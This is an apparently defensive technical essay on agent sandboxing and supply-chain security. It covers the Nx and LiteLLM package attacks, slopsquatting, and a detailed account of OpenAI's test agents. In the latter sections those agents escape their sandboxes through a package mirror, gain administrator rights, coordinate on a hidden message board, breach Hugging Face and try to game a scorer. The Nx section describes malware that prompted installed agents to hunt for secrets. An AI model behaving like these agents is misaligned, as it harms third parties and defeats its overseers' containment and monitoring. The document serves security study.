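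*Evaluating Container Debloaters* (Hassan, Tahir and colleagues, 2023) tested SlimToolkit on seven applications. SlimToolkit reduced their size by 79 per cent on average, but the MySQL database then failed every test and Python failed a quarter of them. Two other tools, Confine and Speaker, passed every test. They leave files in place and block system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, for example to open a file or start another program. Speaker allows one set of calls while a container starts and a smaller set afterwards. That could suit the billing agent, which has no reason to start other programs once it is running. If the kernel refused such requests, an intruder could download BusyBox but not start it, though they could still run JavaScript inside the agent's own process.

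Other tools cut unused code out of individual programs, and their record is worse. Brown and colleagues tested ten of them on 20 programs. Only 22 per cent of attempts on the medium and complex programs produced a program that could complete a performance test, and 13 per cent of all attempts produced one that passed every check. The tools succeeded in half of their attempts to remove library code that a program never calls, but in only about 3 per cent of their attempts to remove unwanted features.

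Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, removed unneeded code from 11 programs by hand to get correct versions for comparison, then ran eight debloating tools on the originals. Tools that relied on test runs removed up to 94 per cent of the code they should have kept. They often deleted error handling, because tests rarely trigger errors. A program trimmed this way can pass its tests and then crash, or become easier to attack, when something unusual happens.

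Some researchers measure security by counting "gadgets", short pieces of a program's existing code that an attacker can chain together after exploiting a memory flaw. Brown and Pande (2019), in *Is Less Really More?*, found that debloating (removing unneeded code) lowered the total in all 21 of their trials but created new gadgets at a high rate, because the compiler arranges the remaining code differently. An attacker needs only a few suitable gadgets, so a lower total may not help. But Brown and colleagues found that in 109 of 136 debloated programs no gadget stayed at its old address, so an attack prepared for the original program would fail.

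These failure rates do not carry over directly to distroless images. A debloating tool deletes files that appear unnecessary, whereas a team using a two-stage build starts with very little and adds what the application needs. If a library is missing, the application usually fails to start, so the team finds out before release. Problems are harder to catch in packages that call an outside program only occasionally, for instance to convert an image, because they may not fail until weeks later.

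The studies also suggest why trimming is a poor fit for general-purpose agents. Bilal and colleagues could remove more than half the code of the nginx web server when it only had to serve fixed pages, but only 8 per cent of sed, a text-editing program, because they had to support scripts written by users, which may call on almost any feature. An agent that writes its own commands poses the same difficulty, because nobody can tell from its past tasks which tools it will need next.

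### Debugging and forensics

To investigate a faulty container, an engineer normally opens a shell inside it, lists the running programs and reads the configuration files. *Harden Docker Container Images*, a page in the documentation for Istio, a networking system that runs on Kubernetes, warns that distroless images lack all debugging tools. Engineers usually leave the application running and attach a temporary second container that has a shell and other tools. The Kubernetes command for this is "kubectl debug", and Docker sells a similar tool.

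According to the monitoring company Dash0, the two containers share a view of the running programs, and Linux presents each program's files as a folder that the engineer can open from the debug container. When the engineer leaves, the debug container stops and the application's image is unchanged. Access can fail if the two containers run under different user accounts, a common problem with images that run as an ordinary user. Using Google's debug variants is easier, but Dash0 advises against it in production because they put the shell back permanently.

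Investigators of a break-in face a similar problem. The "is" malware kept its decoded script in memory and left no readable copy on disk, so restarting the container would have destroyed that evidence. A debug container lets investigators examine the process while it is still running, but only if the team has practised this and given the right people permission. Without a shell there is also no record of typed commands, so the team needs logs of network connections and new processes, stored outside the container. One advantage is that a running shell becomes a warning sign, unless it belongs to an engineer's debug session.

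Anyone with permission to attach debug containers can put a full set of tools next to the application and may be able to read its files and passwords. Kubernetes treats this as a separate permission, so a company can give it to a few engineers and withhold it from the agent's account.

### Running the agent's commands elsewhere

An agent that needs a shell can still run partly in a minimal image if a company splits it in two. The control process runs in a distroless image, sends text to the model, receives the model's requests and holds the credentials. A separate worker container has a shell, an interpreter and any other tools, but no credentials, and the system deletes it after the task.

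Hassan and colleagues describe a precedent, a tool called Cimplifier. It divides an ordinary application's container into several smaller ones, each with only the files it needs, and lets them communicate only where necessary.

Suppose a customer asks the billing agent for a chart of last year's payments:

1. The model requests the customer's invoices, and the control process fetches them with its fixed query.
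2. The model writes a short Python program to draw the chart.
3. The control process sends the program and the invoices to a new worker, which has no network access.
4. The worker runs the program and returns the picture. The control process passes it to the customer and deletes the worker.

If someone tricks the model into writing malicious code, that code can read only one customer's invoices. It can use the shell and the interpreter, but it can't find a database password because none is there, and it has no connection for sending data out.

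The division works only if no one can use the control process to bypass it. Some teams give an agent direct access to Docker's control interface so that it can create workers. An intruder in the control process could then start a container with any tools and with access to the host's files. A small separate service that can start only one approved type of worker is safer. The worker's output is also a risk, because it may contain text that misleads the model on its next turn.

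Some jobs are harder to divide. An agent that repairs a live database has to run commands that reach it, so the worker needs either a credential or a go-between that checks each request. Dividing the agent also does not protect against a package like "is", which would run inside the control process, where the credentials are. The control process should therefore use as few outside packages as possible, and its firewall should allow connections only to the worker, the database and the model's provider.

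## The Nx attack and packages installed by agents

An agent that can run a package manager can install outside code in the middle of a task, often before any programmer has looked at the packages it chose. The dangers are mostly the same as when a person installs packages. Programmers were installing Nx, a tool for building and testing large JavaScript projects, about six million times a week when attackers published malicious versions of it on 26 August 2025. The malware used AI agents it found on victims' machines to look for secrets.

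### How installing a package runs code

Suppose a coding agent needs to draw charts and runs npm's install command with the name of a charting package. The installation has five steps:

1. npm sends the name to the registry, a public server that stores packages, and receives a list of the available versions. Anyone can publish a package under a name that nobody has taken.
2. npm chooses a version. If the project specifies an exact one, npm takes it. Otherwise it takes the newest version that the project's rules allow, so the same command can bring in different code on different days.
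3. npm reads which other packages this one depends on and repeats the first two steps for each, then for their own dependencies. The indirect ones are called transitive dependencies, and one command can bring in hundreds of them.
4. npm downloads and unpacks everything. Some projects have a lock file, which records the exact version of every package and a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. If a download does not match its hash, npm rejects it.
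5. Until July 2026, npm then ran any install scripts that the packages contained. Some packages use these scripts to compile a component written in C.

Install scripts run with the permissions of whoever started the installation, so a script in a transitive dependency has the same access to files, environment variables and the network as one in the package the agent asked for. *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes GitHub, which runs npm, calling install scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem".

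### How the attackers published the bad versions

The attackers got in through an automated check that the Nx team added on 21 August. It checked the titles of pull requests, which are changes that anyone can propose to a project's code. The check pasted each title into a shell command, so any shell code in a title would run on the build machine. Someone pointed this out on X that night, and the team removed the check from the project's main branch the next day.

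Older branches still contained the vulnerable check on pull request titles, according to a copy of Nx's security advisory published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. On 24 August an attacker opened a pull request, probably against one of those branches. The commands in its title obtained a GitHub token with write access to the project and used it to start Nx's publishing pipeline with an altered script. That script sent the attacker the npm publishing token. The team had considered the title check fairly harmless because it had no access to secrets, but it could start the publishing pipeline, which had access to them. Goel described the same weakness in an agent that could trigger a build pipeline.

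The first bad versions appeared at 6.32 p.m. US Eastern time on 26 August. A user reported them on GitHub two hours later, a team member noticed the report at 9.58 p.m., and npm removed most of them at 10.44 p.m., just over four hours after the first appeared. Two lesser-known packages stayed up until the next morning. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, the team's post-mortem, that the bad versions lacked the signature that shows which pipeline built a package. The missing signature helped the team work out what had happened, but it didn't protect users, because npm also installs unsigned packages.

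Some victims had no project that used Nx. They had the Nx Console extension in their code editor, and whenever the editor opened, the extension installed the latest version of Nx just to check its version number. The advisory lists AI agents among the other ways a package can be installed without the user intending it.

### Using the victims' own AI agents

An install script collected environment variables and tokens for GitHub and npm, then used GitHub's command-line program to post them in a new public repository under the victim's account. The attackers therefore needed no server of their own to receive the data.

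The script also looked for the command-line versions of three AI agents: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q. If it found one, it started the agent with permission prompts turned off and told it to list files that might hold passwords, keys or cryptocurrency wallets. The malware then uploaded the listed files. The attackers changed the wording of the prompt during the evening, and one version presented the search as an authorised security test. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, found that this version led to more refusals.

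Wiz and GitGuardian (2025), a company that detects leaked secrets, both examined the stolen data. Their counts differ, partly because GitHub was deleting the repositories while they collected the data.

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Victims with an AI agent installed | About 50% | 33% |
| Success of the AI search | Took files in under a quarter of cases | Produced a file list on 95 of the 366 machines where the malware tried it |
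| Secrets exposed at first | More than 2,000, from over 1,700 users | 2,349, in 1,079 repositories |
| Private repositories later made public | More than 6,700, from at least 480 accounts | 10,767 |

The AI search failed for several reasons. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and almost a quarter of the Gemini searches failed because Gemini could read only its working folder by default. Other agents had no credit left or were not set up properly. Many searched only Nx's own folder and returned about 15 harmless files. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files that the agents helped steal, so the ordinary code in the script did most of the harm.

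Most of the later damage came from the stolen GitHub tokens. Almost 90 per cent of them still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the repositories that exposed them. On 28 August the attackers began using the tokens to make victims' private repositories public, and GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in them. Revoking the tokens promptly would have prevented much of this, even after the malware had run.

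Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports that the security researcher Paul McCarty sees the use of installed agents as a development of "living off the land". An installed agent is a developer tool that an intruder can use, much as the Morris worm used the C compiler. The agent can search files, write programs and run commands, and the intruder only has to describe the task. The malware contains an English request instead of a search program, so a security product that looks for suspicious code may miss it.

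The Nx malware ran under the user's account, so it could already read every file the agents could, and using them gave it no extra permissions. An intruder gains more from an agent that is logged in to other services, such as a company's email or cloud account, because the agent then provides access as well as skill. The failed Gemini searches suggest that an agent is less useful to an intruder if it can act only in its working folder.

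The agent's own software can also be malicious. According to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026), a compromised extension for Anthropic's coding agent added a login key to users' machines and sent out details about them.

Removing developer tools from production machines would have done little to stop the Nx attack. Nx is a build tool, so it runs on development and build machines, which need compilers and package managers. GitGuardian found that 85 per cent of the infected machines ran macOS, which suggests that most were programmers' own computers. Those computers held credentials that gave access to much more than the machines themselves.

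### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes write code that uses a nonexistent package. If an attacker has registered the invented name, the install command fetches the attacker's package. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting, after "typosquatting", the older trick of registering common misspellings.

In a study published in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often language models invent package names. They gave programming questions, taken from Stack Overflow or written by a language model, to 16 models from 2023 and 2024, and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Commercial models invented 5.2 per cent of the packages they named, and open-source models 21.7 per cent. The researchers counted 205,474 different invented names, 81 per cent of which were each produced by only one model.

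Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names they gave against the live registries that November. The models had invented between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the names. Commercial models had therefore improved little, if at all, since 2024, but the one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, did as well as the others. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models.

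These models are no longer the strongest available, and Churilov did not test agents that can look up packages. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error message and can search for the right name. A chatbot's user might get the same error, but might also notice a strange name before running the command, which nobody can do when an agent installs packages without approval.

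The danger therefore depends on how many invented names somebody has registered. Of the 2,282 that Churilov confirmed, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. If models suggest these 25 names about as often as the other invented names, roughly one package mention in 2,000 would lead to a newly registered package, which may well be harmless. The risk could be higher, because an attacker would choose names that models suggest often. But Churilov's list of 104 shared names was accidentally public for those six months, and people registered only one of them.

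Churilov's count leaves out invented names that were already in use. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of small models that run on a user's own computer, found that half of the names they invented already existed on PyPI, Python's public registry, as low-quality or lookalike packages. Many of its prompts were designed to provoke mistakes, so the proportion may be lower in ordinary use. Even so, an agent cannot rely on checking that a package exists to catch invented names. Churilov also found at least 23 suggested names that had once belonged to malware that the registries removed.

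### LiteLLM, March 2026

Agents can also install malicious versions of real packages. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface, and many agent frameworks depend on it. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), attackers obtained a publishing token after compromising Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's build pipeline. On 24 March 2026 they uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI.

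FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes how a poisoned version of LiteLLM reached an engineer's laptop. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, automatically started an MCP server, a small program that gives an agent extra tools. It used uvx, which downloads a program's dependencies and then runs the program. The server depended on LiteLLM without specifying a version. Without any instruction from the engineer or the model, uvx therefore fetched the newest version, which the attackers had uploaded minutes earlier.

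HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that the malware in both versions ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy module, so it did not need an install script. The second version also contained a file that Python runs every time it starts, even if the program does not use LiteLLM. The malware collected environment variables, login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and sent them to an address resembling LiteLLM's own.

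A programming error revealed the malware. The start-up file launched another copy of Python, which ran the start-up file again, until the laptop had 11,000 processes and froze. When the engineer asked Claude Code to investigate, it first attributed the strange commands to its own normal operation, and it found the malicious package only after further questions. The malware's commands had blended in with the agent's usual ones, much as the Morris worm's had blended in with ordinary programming at the MIT Media Lab.

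LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI, which removed them, puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. It estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version instead of a pinned one.

### What each defence would have stopped

Four common defences act at different steps of the installation. The table assumes that users apply the settings to the whole machine.

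| Case | Exact versions in a lock file | Install scripts turned off | Three-day wait for new releases | Packages fixed at build time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, as part of a project | Yes, if the file listed an older version | Yes | Yes | Not on a programmer's laptop |
| Nx, through the editor extension | No, the extension took the latest version | Yes | Yes | Not on a programmer's laptop |
| LiteLLM, through an agent's tool server | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if the build came before the attack |
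| An invented name that an attacker registered months ago | No | Only if the malware is in an install script | No | Yes, if the agent cannot add packages |

Specifying exact versions, or "pinning", protects a project from a bad release that appears later. The lock file has to cover transitive dependencies as well, because LiteLLM was often installed as one. It also needs hashes, but PyPI warns that the command "pip freeze" records only names and versions. Pinning does not help an agent choose a package for the first time, and if the agent picks a malicious one, later installs from the lock file will include it.

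Turning off install scripts would have stopped the Nx malware, and npm now does this by default. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that npm 12, released in July 2026, runs a dependency's install scripts only if the project explicitly allows them. Another package manager, pnpm, made a similar change in January 2025, according to the blogger Stéphane Robert. Robert also describes a June 2026 attack that used install scripts in 57 packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building agents.

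npm's older option for disabling scripts had a gap. GitHub (2026) warned in February that a dependency fetched from a Git repository could replace the git program that npm calls, and so run code during installation even with scripts turned off. npm 12 therefore also blocks Git dependencies unless the user allows them.

Attackers can avoid install scripts by putting malware in the code that a program loads later. Attackers did this with LiteLLM and the "is" package. *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (The Hacker News, September 2026) describes another case, involving a package that had recorded millions of downloads. Turning off install scripts still helps when one machine installs a package and a more restricted one runs it. It helps a coding agent less, because the agent often runs the new code on the same machine moments after installing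 it.

A waiting period for new releases would have stopped both the Nx and LiteLLM attacks, since the registries removed almost all the bad versions within hours and the rest within a day. Since April 2026, pnpm has refused releases less than 24 hours old by default. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies, waits three days. It exempts security fixes, because delaying them would leave known flaws open. An attacker who knew of the delay could publish malware that stayed inactive for a week, but it would then have to escape detection for longer.

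Users raised the alarm about both Nx and LiteLLM, so if everyone waited three days before installing new releases, some bad ones might be discovered three days later. Others can be found without anyone using them in a project. Researchers scan new packages on PyPI, and trusted reporters triggered the automatic quarantine of telnyx, another package that the same attackers compromised. That quarantine took 3 hours 42 minutes, which is short compared with a three-day wait.

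Fixing the set of packages at build time, as in the billing agent's two-stage build, suits a production agent with a stable task. LiteLLM reports that users of its official Docker image were not affected by the attack because the image used pinned versions. Without pinning or a waiting period, a team that built on the afternoon of the attack would have put the malware into production. A general coding agent is harder to restrict this way because it may need a package that nobody anticipated.

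None of these measures limits what malware can take once it runs. The Nx team replaced its permanent npm token with short-lived credentials and now requires a person to approve each release. An agent can also install unfamiliar packages in a worker container that has no credentials, like the one that drew the billing agent's chart.

An agent with a shell may also be able to turn the protections off. PyPI documents a setting that cancels the waiting period for one installation, and npm has a command for approving a package's scripts. An agent whose installation fails might use either to finish its task, even if no attacker is involved. Rules in a settings file that the agent can change therefore offer weak protection. A company can enforce them more reliably on a package mirror that the agent cannot reconfigure, provided the agent cannot reach the public registries another way.

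## OpenAI's test sandboxes and the package server that led outside

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used a package mirror to get out of sandboxes that had no direct internet access. OpenAI had provided the mirror partly for safety, so that agents could install packages without contacting the public registries. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in and the two months of warning signs before it.

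### The design before the incident

OpenAI ran each training or test task in its own container, with a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. It controlled the container's network access separately, under rules that varied by task. Some tasks had no internet access, while others could load web pages through a cache that OpenAI controlled.

The package mirror was Artifactory, a product from the software company JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that Artifactory had internet access so that it could download packages. The containers could therefore reach a server that was connected to the internet, although they had no direct route to the internet themselves. Many tasks used the same credential to log in to Artifactory.

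The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets software with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure its models' maximum ability. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers.

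### A message board in the mirror, May 2026

The trouble began in training, when mistakes in OpenAI's setup made some tasks impossible. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch them, but in the process it wrote a file to the mirror. On 12 May another agent, whose task depended on a missing file, left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared credential for installing packages also let agents write files, so they did not have to exploit any flaw.

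On 26 May agents used a flaw in Artifactory to make it send requests to outside addresses for them. The containers' network rules did not stop these requests, because they came from Artifactory. Agents later shared the method on the message board. Also on 26 May, agents on an unrelated task found another indirect route, going through the web cache and using leaked Hugging Face credentials to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site.

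Later models could build on these discoveries. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) is based on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. It reports that OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June, and that this model could read the messages earlier models had left. OpenAI also found that agents had sometimes earned a reward in training after tampering with the systems around a task, which made them more likely to tamper again.

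### Administrator access and an outage

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym found a previously unknown flaw in the way Artifactory renewed login tokens. They used this flaw and the shared credential to obtain administrator rights. They then created accounts for themselves and installed plug-ins that let them run commands on the mirror. By 4 July they were using Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working.

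OpenAI's security staff investigated the outage on 5 July and found the unauthorised accounts and plug-ins. They took the mirror offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt copy running early the next day. The rebuild erased the message board. The staff stopped giving new tasks the shared credential, blocked the routes the agents had exploited, and limited the kinds of request agents could send. They also reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

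### Renewed access from 8 July

The new restrictions worked at first. On 6 July the mirror rejected three requests for outside addresses. But shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public bug-tracking site through the rebuilt mirror.

That afternoon, agents also started a new message board. They could no longer use the old credential, but they found that Artifactory let them create folders without logging in, so they wrote their messages as folder names.

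OpenAI brought in METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the main message board by 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They could post with only the permissions needed to install packages. Artifactory is not designed to hide one user's activity from another, so agents had noticed each other's downloads before they began exchanging messages.

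On 9 July, two agents broke out of their containers and gained administrator rights on the virtual machines around them. One of them tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it despite those rights. It then connected through Artifactory, the package mirror.

Agents also tried to use the mirror to spread software. They replaced its stored copy of a trusted container image with one of their own, which any machine requesting the trusted image would have received instead. OpenAI found no sign that any machine ran it. Whoever controls a shared mirror can send malicious packages to every machine that installs from it.

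On 13 July, after breaking into Hugging Face, the agents took control of Artifactory through another previously unknown flaw and stole the key it used to sign administrator credentials. On 19 July, agents used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape from one of Artifactory's containers and take over the machine running it. From there they gained administrator rights over a group of OpenAI's research servers and read 956 secrets from a cloud service that stored credentials.

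### The alarms

People or monitoring systems at OpenAI noticed something wrong on at least four occasions.

| Date | What they noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
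| 5 July | The outage led staff to the administrator-level break-in | OpenAI rebuilt the mirror and resumed testing two days later |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's cloud accounts | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials that the agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. From this, the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

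The Stack, a technology news site, quoted an early comment from Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, that there seemed to be no monitoring of the environment apart from recordings of the models' output. OpenAI's later report shows that the monitoring did work on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and that staff then let the test continue. Staff may have considered a network scan unremarkable in a test where agents are supposed to attack software, just as running a compiler is unremarkable on a coding agent's machine.

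OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI reached this conclusion afterwards, when it knew what to look for, and an alert achieves little unless someone acts on it, as the June alarm showed.

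### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that had more time to reason were also more likely to join the discussion.

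Many of these tasks were probably impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. That is more than the 22 per cent that no model had solved, probably because an agent can sometimes get the flag another way.

Within hours of starting the main message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not simply submit these flags, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

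These findings are limited because Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read more than a thousand very long records. They warn that the model made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably. The link between unsolved tasks and the message board is better supported, since it comes from OpenAI's own count and fits what happened in May, when agents first misused the mirror because files were missing.

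After the incident, OpenAI created a test to measure how often agents taking ExploitGym would compromise systems outside their task. Using the instructions and harness (the software around the model) from its products could reduce this behaviour more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it identifies the harness as ChatGPT's in one part of its report and as that of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

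Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough on its own when a company runs so many agents. If it had reduced the 1,200 agents on the message board by the same factor, about a dozen would have remained, and it took only one agent to start that board.

### Tool, service or credential

Removing the package manager from the containers would have made little difference, because the agents also had Python. Removing Python and the shell as well would have defeated the purpose of the test, because an agent has to write and run code to exploit a program. OpenAI could have removed the connection to the mirror without removing any of these tools.

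The shared credential, an example of ambient authority, did more harm. Agents used it to write their first messages in May and to gain administrator rights in June. If each task had had its own credential, staff could have seen more easily which agents were misusing the mirror and cut them off individually.

OpenAI removed the shared credential on 6 July, but two days later agents were back on the internet and posting messages without logging in, so the credential was not essential to the July break-in. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) warns that even a leftover credential for uploading files can give agents a shared memory. That fits the events of May better than July's, when agents only needed a server that let them create folders.

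Most of the fault lay in the service. Artifactory was shared by design and agents could write to it, which made the message board possible. It could also connect to the internet, which gave agents a way out once they had found a suitable flaw. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) similarly calls the incident a classic failure to keep systems separate, because every agent could reach one shared component that had network access.

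That criticism is right about the design but understates the models' role. The agents found several flaws that neither JFrog nor OpenAI knew about. The same design might have contained less capable agents for years, which may be why OpenAI considered it safe enough.

JFrog instead concludes that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security. It points out that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Fast repairs are valuable, particularly for the many other companies that use Artifactory, but by OpenAI's account, agents got out again through different flaws within two days of the rebuild. JFrog sells Artifactory and has an interest in an answer that lets customers keep using it as before. Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026), a Canadian government notice, warned in September of reports that attackers were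 exploiting another new flaw.

Other companies can have the same weakness without running hacking tests. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) observes that a program restricted to a list of permitted destinations can also reach anything accessible from a destination it takes over. This applies to build machines and any other system that runs code behind such a list. In the billing agent's case, if the company's mirror can fetch from the internet, adding a route to it may give the agent much wider access than the single firewall opening the administrator intended.

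### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first measures, on 20 July, were mostly meant to contain the damage. Staff disabled 311 repositories, or storage areas, that agents had used for messages on Artifactory, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI had rebuilt the mirror on 6 July, so most of these repositories and accounts probably dated from the following two weeks. The agents had apparently re-established themselves so firmly that deleting one suspicious account would not have been enough.

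OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running and changed the research environment:

- It cut off the containers' access to Artifactory, and later removed Artifactory from the environment completely.
- It required every task to run in a microVM, which has its own kernel.
- It initially denied all outgoing network connections.
- It deleted the private connections between the research environment and the web cache.

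The Stack reports that Abhishek Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, had argued for microVMs over containers in a public talk on 1 July. A microVM makes it much harder for an agent to take over the host machine through a kernel flaw. It would not by itself have closed the route through the mirror, because an agent in a microVM can send the same requests to Artifactory as one in a container. Removing Artifactory and blocking outgoing connections addressed that problem directly.

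OpenAI is now putting two independent layers of network controls around high-risk tasks, one on the sandbox and one on the wider group of servers, so an agent that defeats the first should still have to get past the second. On 9 July, controls outside the virtual machine stopped an agent that already had administrator rights on it, which supports this approach. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. High-risk tasks may not reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies stored web content for specific tasks.

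OpenAI now also requires monitoring of models' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, staff would probably have stopped the June test, because responders had already confirmed that agents were using the mirror in unapproved ways.

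These changes slowed OpenAI's research. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". It later paused one kind of training for its newest models, and in late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI gives no figure for the slowdown, and much of the delay came from extra work on safety and monitoring, so its experience does not show how much replacing a mirror would slow another company's work.

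The outside investigators did not assess these remedies, which were beyond the agreed scope of their work. OpenAI no longer relies on isolation alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that in November the company published an account of its new safeguards, including monitoring of all internal uses of models with tools. According to the article, the incident had shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

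### Substitutes for a live mirror

A company can give its agents packages without giving them a server that fetches from the internet. *Using packages in air-gapped environments*, part of the documentation for the configuration language Pkl, describes three methods for machines without internet access. Proxying sends each outside request through another server. Mirroring provides copies of packages from a different location. Vendoring keeps copies with the project that uses them. OpenAI's Artifactory combined the first two, because it stored packages and fetched new ones on request.

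One substitute is to build the packages into the container image, so that agents have no package server to write to or attack. As with the billing agent's two-stage build, this works best for tasks whose needs are known in advance. Someone has to rebuild and check the image whenever a package changes, and images with many packages take up more storage and may start more slowly. The machine that builds the image also has to get the packages from somewhere. *Building hermetic notebook images for Open Data Hub* (Sok, 2026) describes how a Red Hat team made its image builds work offline and produce repeatable results, so that a fault in a mirror would not disrupt them.

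A second option is a folder of packages that sandboxes can read but not change. Package managers such as pip can install from a folder, so agents can still choose what to install from it. In The Stack, Keirstead calls OpenAI's caching proxy "entirely unnecessary" and recommends a similar setup, in which human operators or other agents would put the packages an agent requests in a read-only location.

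The main drawback is delay. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents in July. If 20,000 agents were running and one in a hundred needed a missing package, staff would have 200 requests to review, and some agents would sit idle while they waited. Using other agents to handle the requests would be faster but would partly recreate the problem. Agents that put messages in folder names could also put them in package requests, and the agent that fetched the packages would need internet access.

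The third option is to keep a mirror but prevent it from fetching anything from outside. A separate machine with an internet connection downloads the packages, and staff or an automatic process copies the approved ones to the mirror. OpenHands' *Agent Sandboxing* recommends something similar, a private registry that holds only the packages the agents need. OpenHands makes software for coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in sandbox design, but the advice follows from what went wrong.

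With this arrangement, agents that took complete control of the mirror would have no internet connection if a firewall outside the mirror enforced the restriction. But they might still leave each other messages, steal credentials or replace packages. The mirror would also need to be separate from other internal systems, because on 19 July agents moved from Artifactory to the servers around it. Staff would have to keep the collection complete and up to date, and security fixes would arrive later than through a live connection. *What Air-Gapped Systems Taught Me About Software Supply-Chain Trust*, an account by a programmer who worked this way, explains that even a simple installation raised questions about compatibility and trust.

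| Method | Could agents exchange messages through it? | Could agents reach the internet through it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mirror in July | Yes | Yes, by exploiting a flaw | Little work for each new package |
| Packages built into the image | No | No | Rebuilding images, and predicting what tasks need |
| Read-only file store | Not through the files, but perhaps through requests for new ones | No, unless the process that adds packages gives them a route | Waiting for missing packages |
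| Mirror that cannot fetch from outside | Yes, if they can write to it or exploit a flaw | No, if an outside firewall blocks it | Choosing, copying and updating packages |

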